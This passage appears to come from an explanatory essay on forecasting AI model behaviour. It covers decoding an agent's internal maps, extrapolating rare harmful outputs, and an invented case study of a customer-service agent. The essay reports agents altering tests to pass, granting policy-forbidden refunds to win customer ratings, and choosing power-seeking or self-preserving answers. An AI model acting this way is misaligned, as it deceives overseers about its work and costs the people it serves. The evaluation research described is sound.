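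The two accounts can overlap. A request for insecure code changes what kind of character would write it, and also means that an agent motivated to follow instructions would earn the reward. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Mallen tests their account's forecasts against a baseline such as the average of other models. For now, the accounts are more useful for suggesting rival explanations than for choosing between them.

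### Looking inside the model

Researchers might be able to choose between rival explanations by examining a model's internal activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a 20-billion-parameter model find its way to a goal square on a grid. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of each square's contents from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps got only about 70% of squares right, but they usually placed the model and the goal close to their real positions.

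On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its reconstructed map, but about 87% were optimal on the real grid. An observer who assumed the model's map was accurate would therefore have predicted its moves slightly better than one who used the reconstructed map. The reconstructed maps were more useful for explaining mistakes. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches were probably luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good.

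It is also unclear whether the model uses what the researchers decoded. Changing one layer's activity at the positions they had read from did not affect the model's moves. Only changing every layer at once did. The method worked better for the near future than for long plans. A similar decoder predicted the next move 66% of the time but the next five moves only 7%.

Arghal and colleagues knew the model's assigned goal, so they were mostly decoding its beliefs. Its behavior suggested that the goal was not the only influence on it. When they placed a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A forecaster who considered only the assigned goal would have missed the key's influence.

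Internal evidence might still help forecast behavior in new settings. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activity on a question before harmful training could predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. This is a forecast across a real change in the model, which the grid experiments did not include.

### Estimating rare behavior

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. Suppose a company tests an agent on 30,000 customer chats and the agent never reveals another customer's address. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 30,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, there could still be about 100 leaks in a million chats.

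Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. They estimate the probability that a given query produces the bad behavior, for example by sampling many answers to it. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

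ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − k ln n

where c and k come from a line fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. This means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same fraction. In the following invented example, the fraction is 0.75.

| Number of queries, n | Probability for the riskiest query, Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
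| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also gave a model up to 100,000 different system prompts and forecast how likely the worst one was to make it choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical method. The advantage was smaller where a forecast was most needed, on questions where no test prompt had yet made the model favor the bad answer. The errors there were 14 and 18 points.

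Sampling takes a lot of compute, but newer methods need less. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples by drawing answers from a less safe model and correcting for the difference between the two models.

These methods need no theory of the model's goals, but they assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that forecasts will tend to be too low if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may change their queries once they learn how a model responds. The methods therefore extend a forecast to many more queries of the same kind, but not to a new kind.

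### A forecast for a coding agent in customer service

Suppose an online shop wants to use a coding agent to answer customers. The agent usually does good work, but it has sometimes altered a test when it could not get its code to pass. The shop wants to know how often the agent will grant refunds that the shop's policy forbids. The numbers in this example are invented.

The new job changes every part of the agent's context. The agent can now issue refunds, and its mistakes now cost the shop money. It has to rely on customers' claims, which it can't check the way it would check code. Its task is also different, because it has to follow a policy and deal with a person who may argue.

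The forecaster considers three explanations for the altered tests. The agent may want high scores, as Mallen's account suggests. It may act like a character who cuts corners, as the persona account suggests. Or altering tests may be a habit it has only when coding. To tell them apart, the forecaster replays old chats between customers and the shop's human staff, with the agent in place of the staff. In half of the replays, the agent learns that the customer will rate the chat.

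| Explanation | Forbidden refunds if the customer will rate the chat | Forbidden refunds if nobody will |
|---|---|---|
| It wants high scores | Many | Few |
| It acts like a character who cuts corners | Many | Many |
| It has a habit limited to coding | About as many as other models | About as many as other models |

The agent grants 14% of forbidden refunds when it expects a rating and 4% when it doesn't, for an average of 9%. Other models grant about 10% either way. This supports the first explanation, although the agent might instead treat a request for a rating as a sign that the shop wants its customers kept happy. Which explanation is right doesn't affect a forecast of refunds unless the shop changes how it uses ratings.

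If the explanation is right, the rate for any kind of request should be 4% plus 10 percentage points times the share of customers making that kind of request who will rate the chat. If 40% will, the forecast is 8%. The forecaster predicts the rate for four kinds of request that were not in the first set of replays, then runs the agent on them. The two baselines are other models' average rate on the same requests and the agent's own average of 9%.

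| Kind of request | Customers who will rate the chat | Goal-based forecast | Other models' average | Agent's earlier average | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late returns | 40% | 8% | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Lost parcels | 60% | 10% | 12% | 9% | 14% |
| Subscriptions | 10% | 5% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Gift cards | 50% | 9% | 11% | 9% | 21% |
| **Average error, in points** | | **4.75** | **5.25** | **6.25** | |

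The goal-based forecast does best, but it beats the other models' average by only half a point on four kinds of request, which could easily be chance. All three methods badly underestimate refunds for gift cards, so something other than ratings must matter there. The forecaster should read the gift card chats before trusting the explanation further.

The shop is about to start handling warranty claims, for which it has no old chats. It expects 40% of these customers to rate the chat, so the goal-based forecast is again 8%. The largest miss in the table was for gift cards, where the actual rate was 2.3 times the forecast. If warranty claims are no more unusual than the other four kinds of request, this forecast has a one in five chance of missing by a larger factor than any of the four did. Dividing and multiplying 8% by the gift card factor therefore gives an 80% range of about 3% to 19%.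 A 95% range by the same method would require testing 19 kinds of request.

The range also depends on customers behaving as they did in the old chats. Some may discover that the agent gives in when they mention a rating, and tell others. The first week of real warranty claims would show whether this is happening, so the shop could cap the agent's refunds for that week and have the forecaster update the range before lifting the cap.
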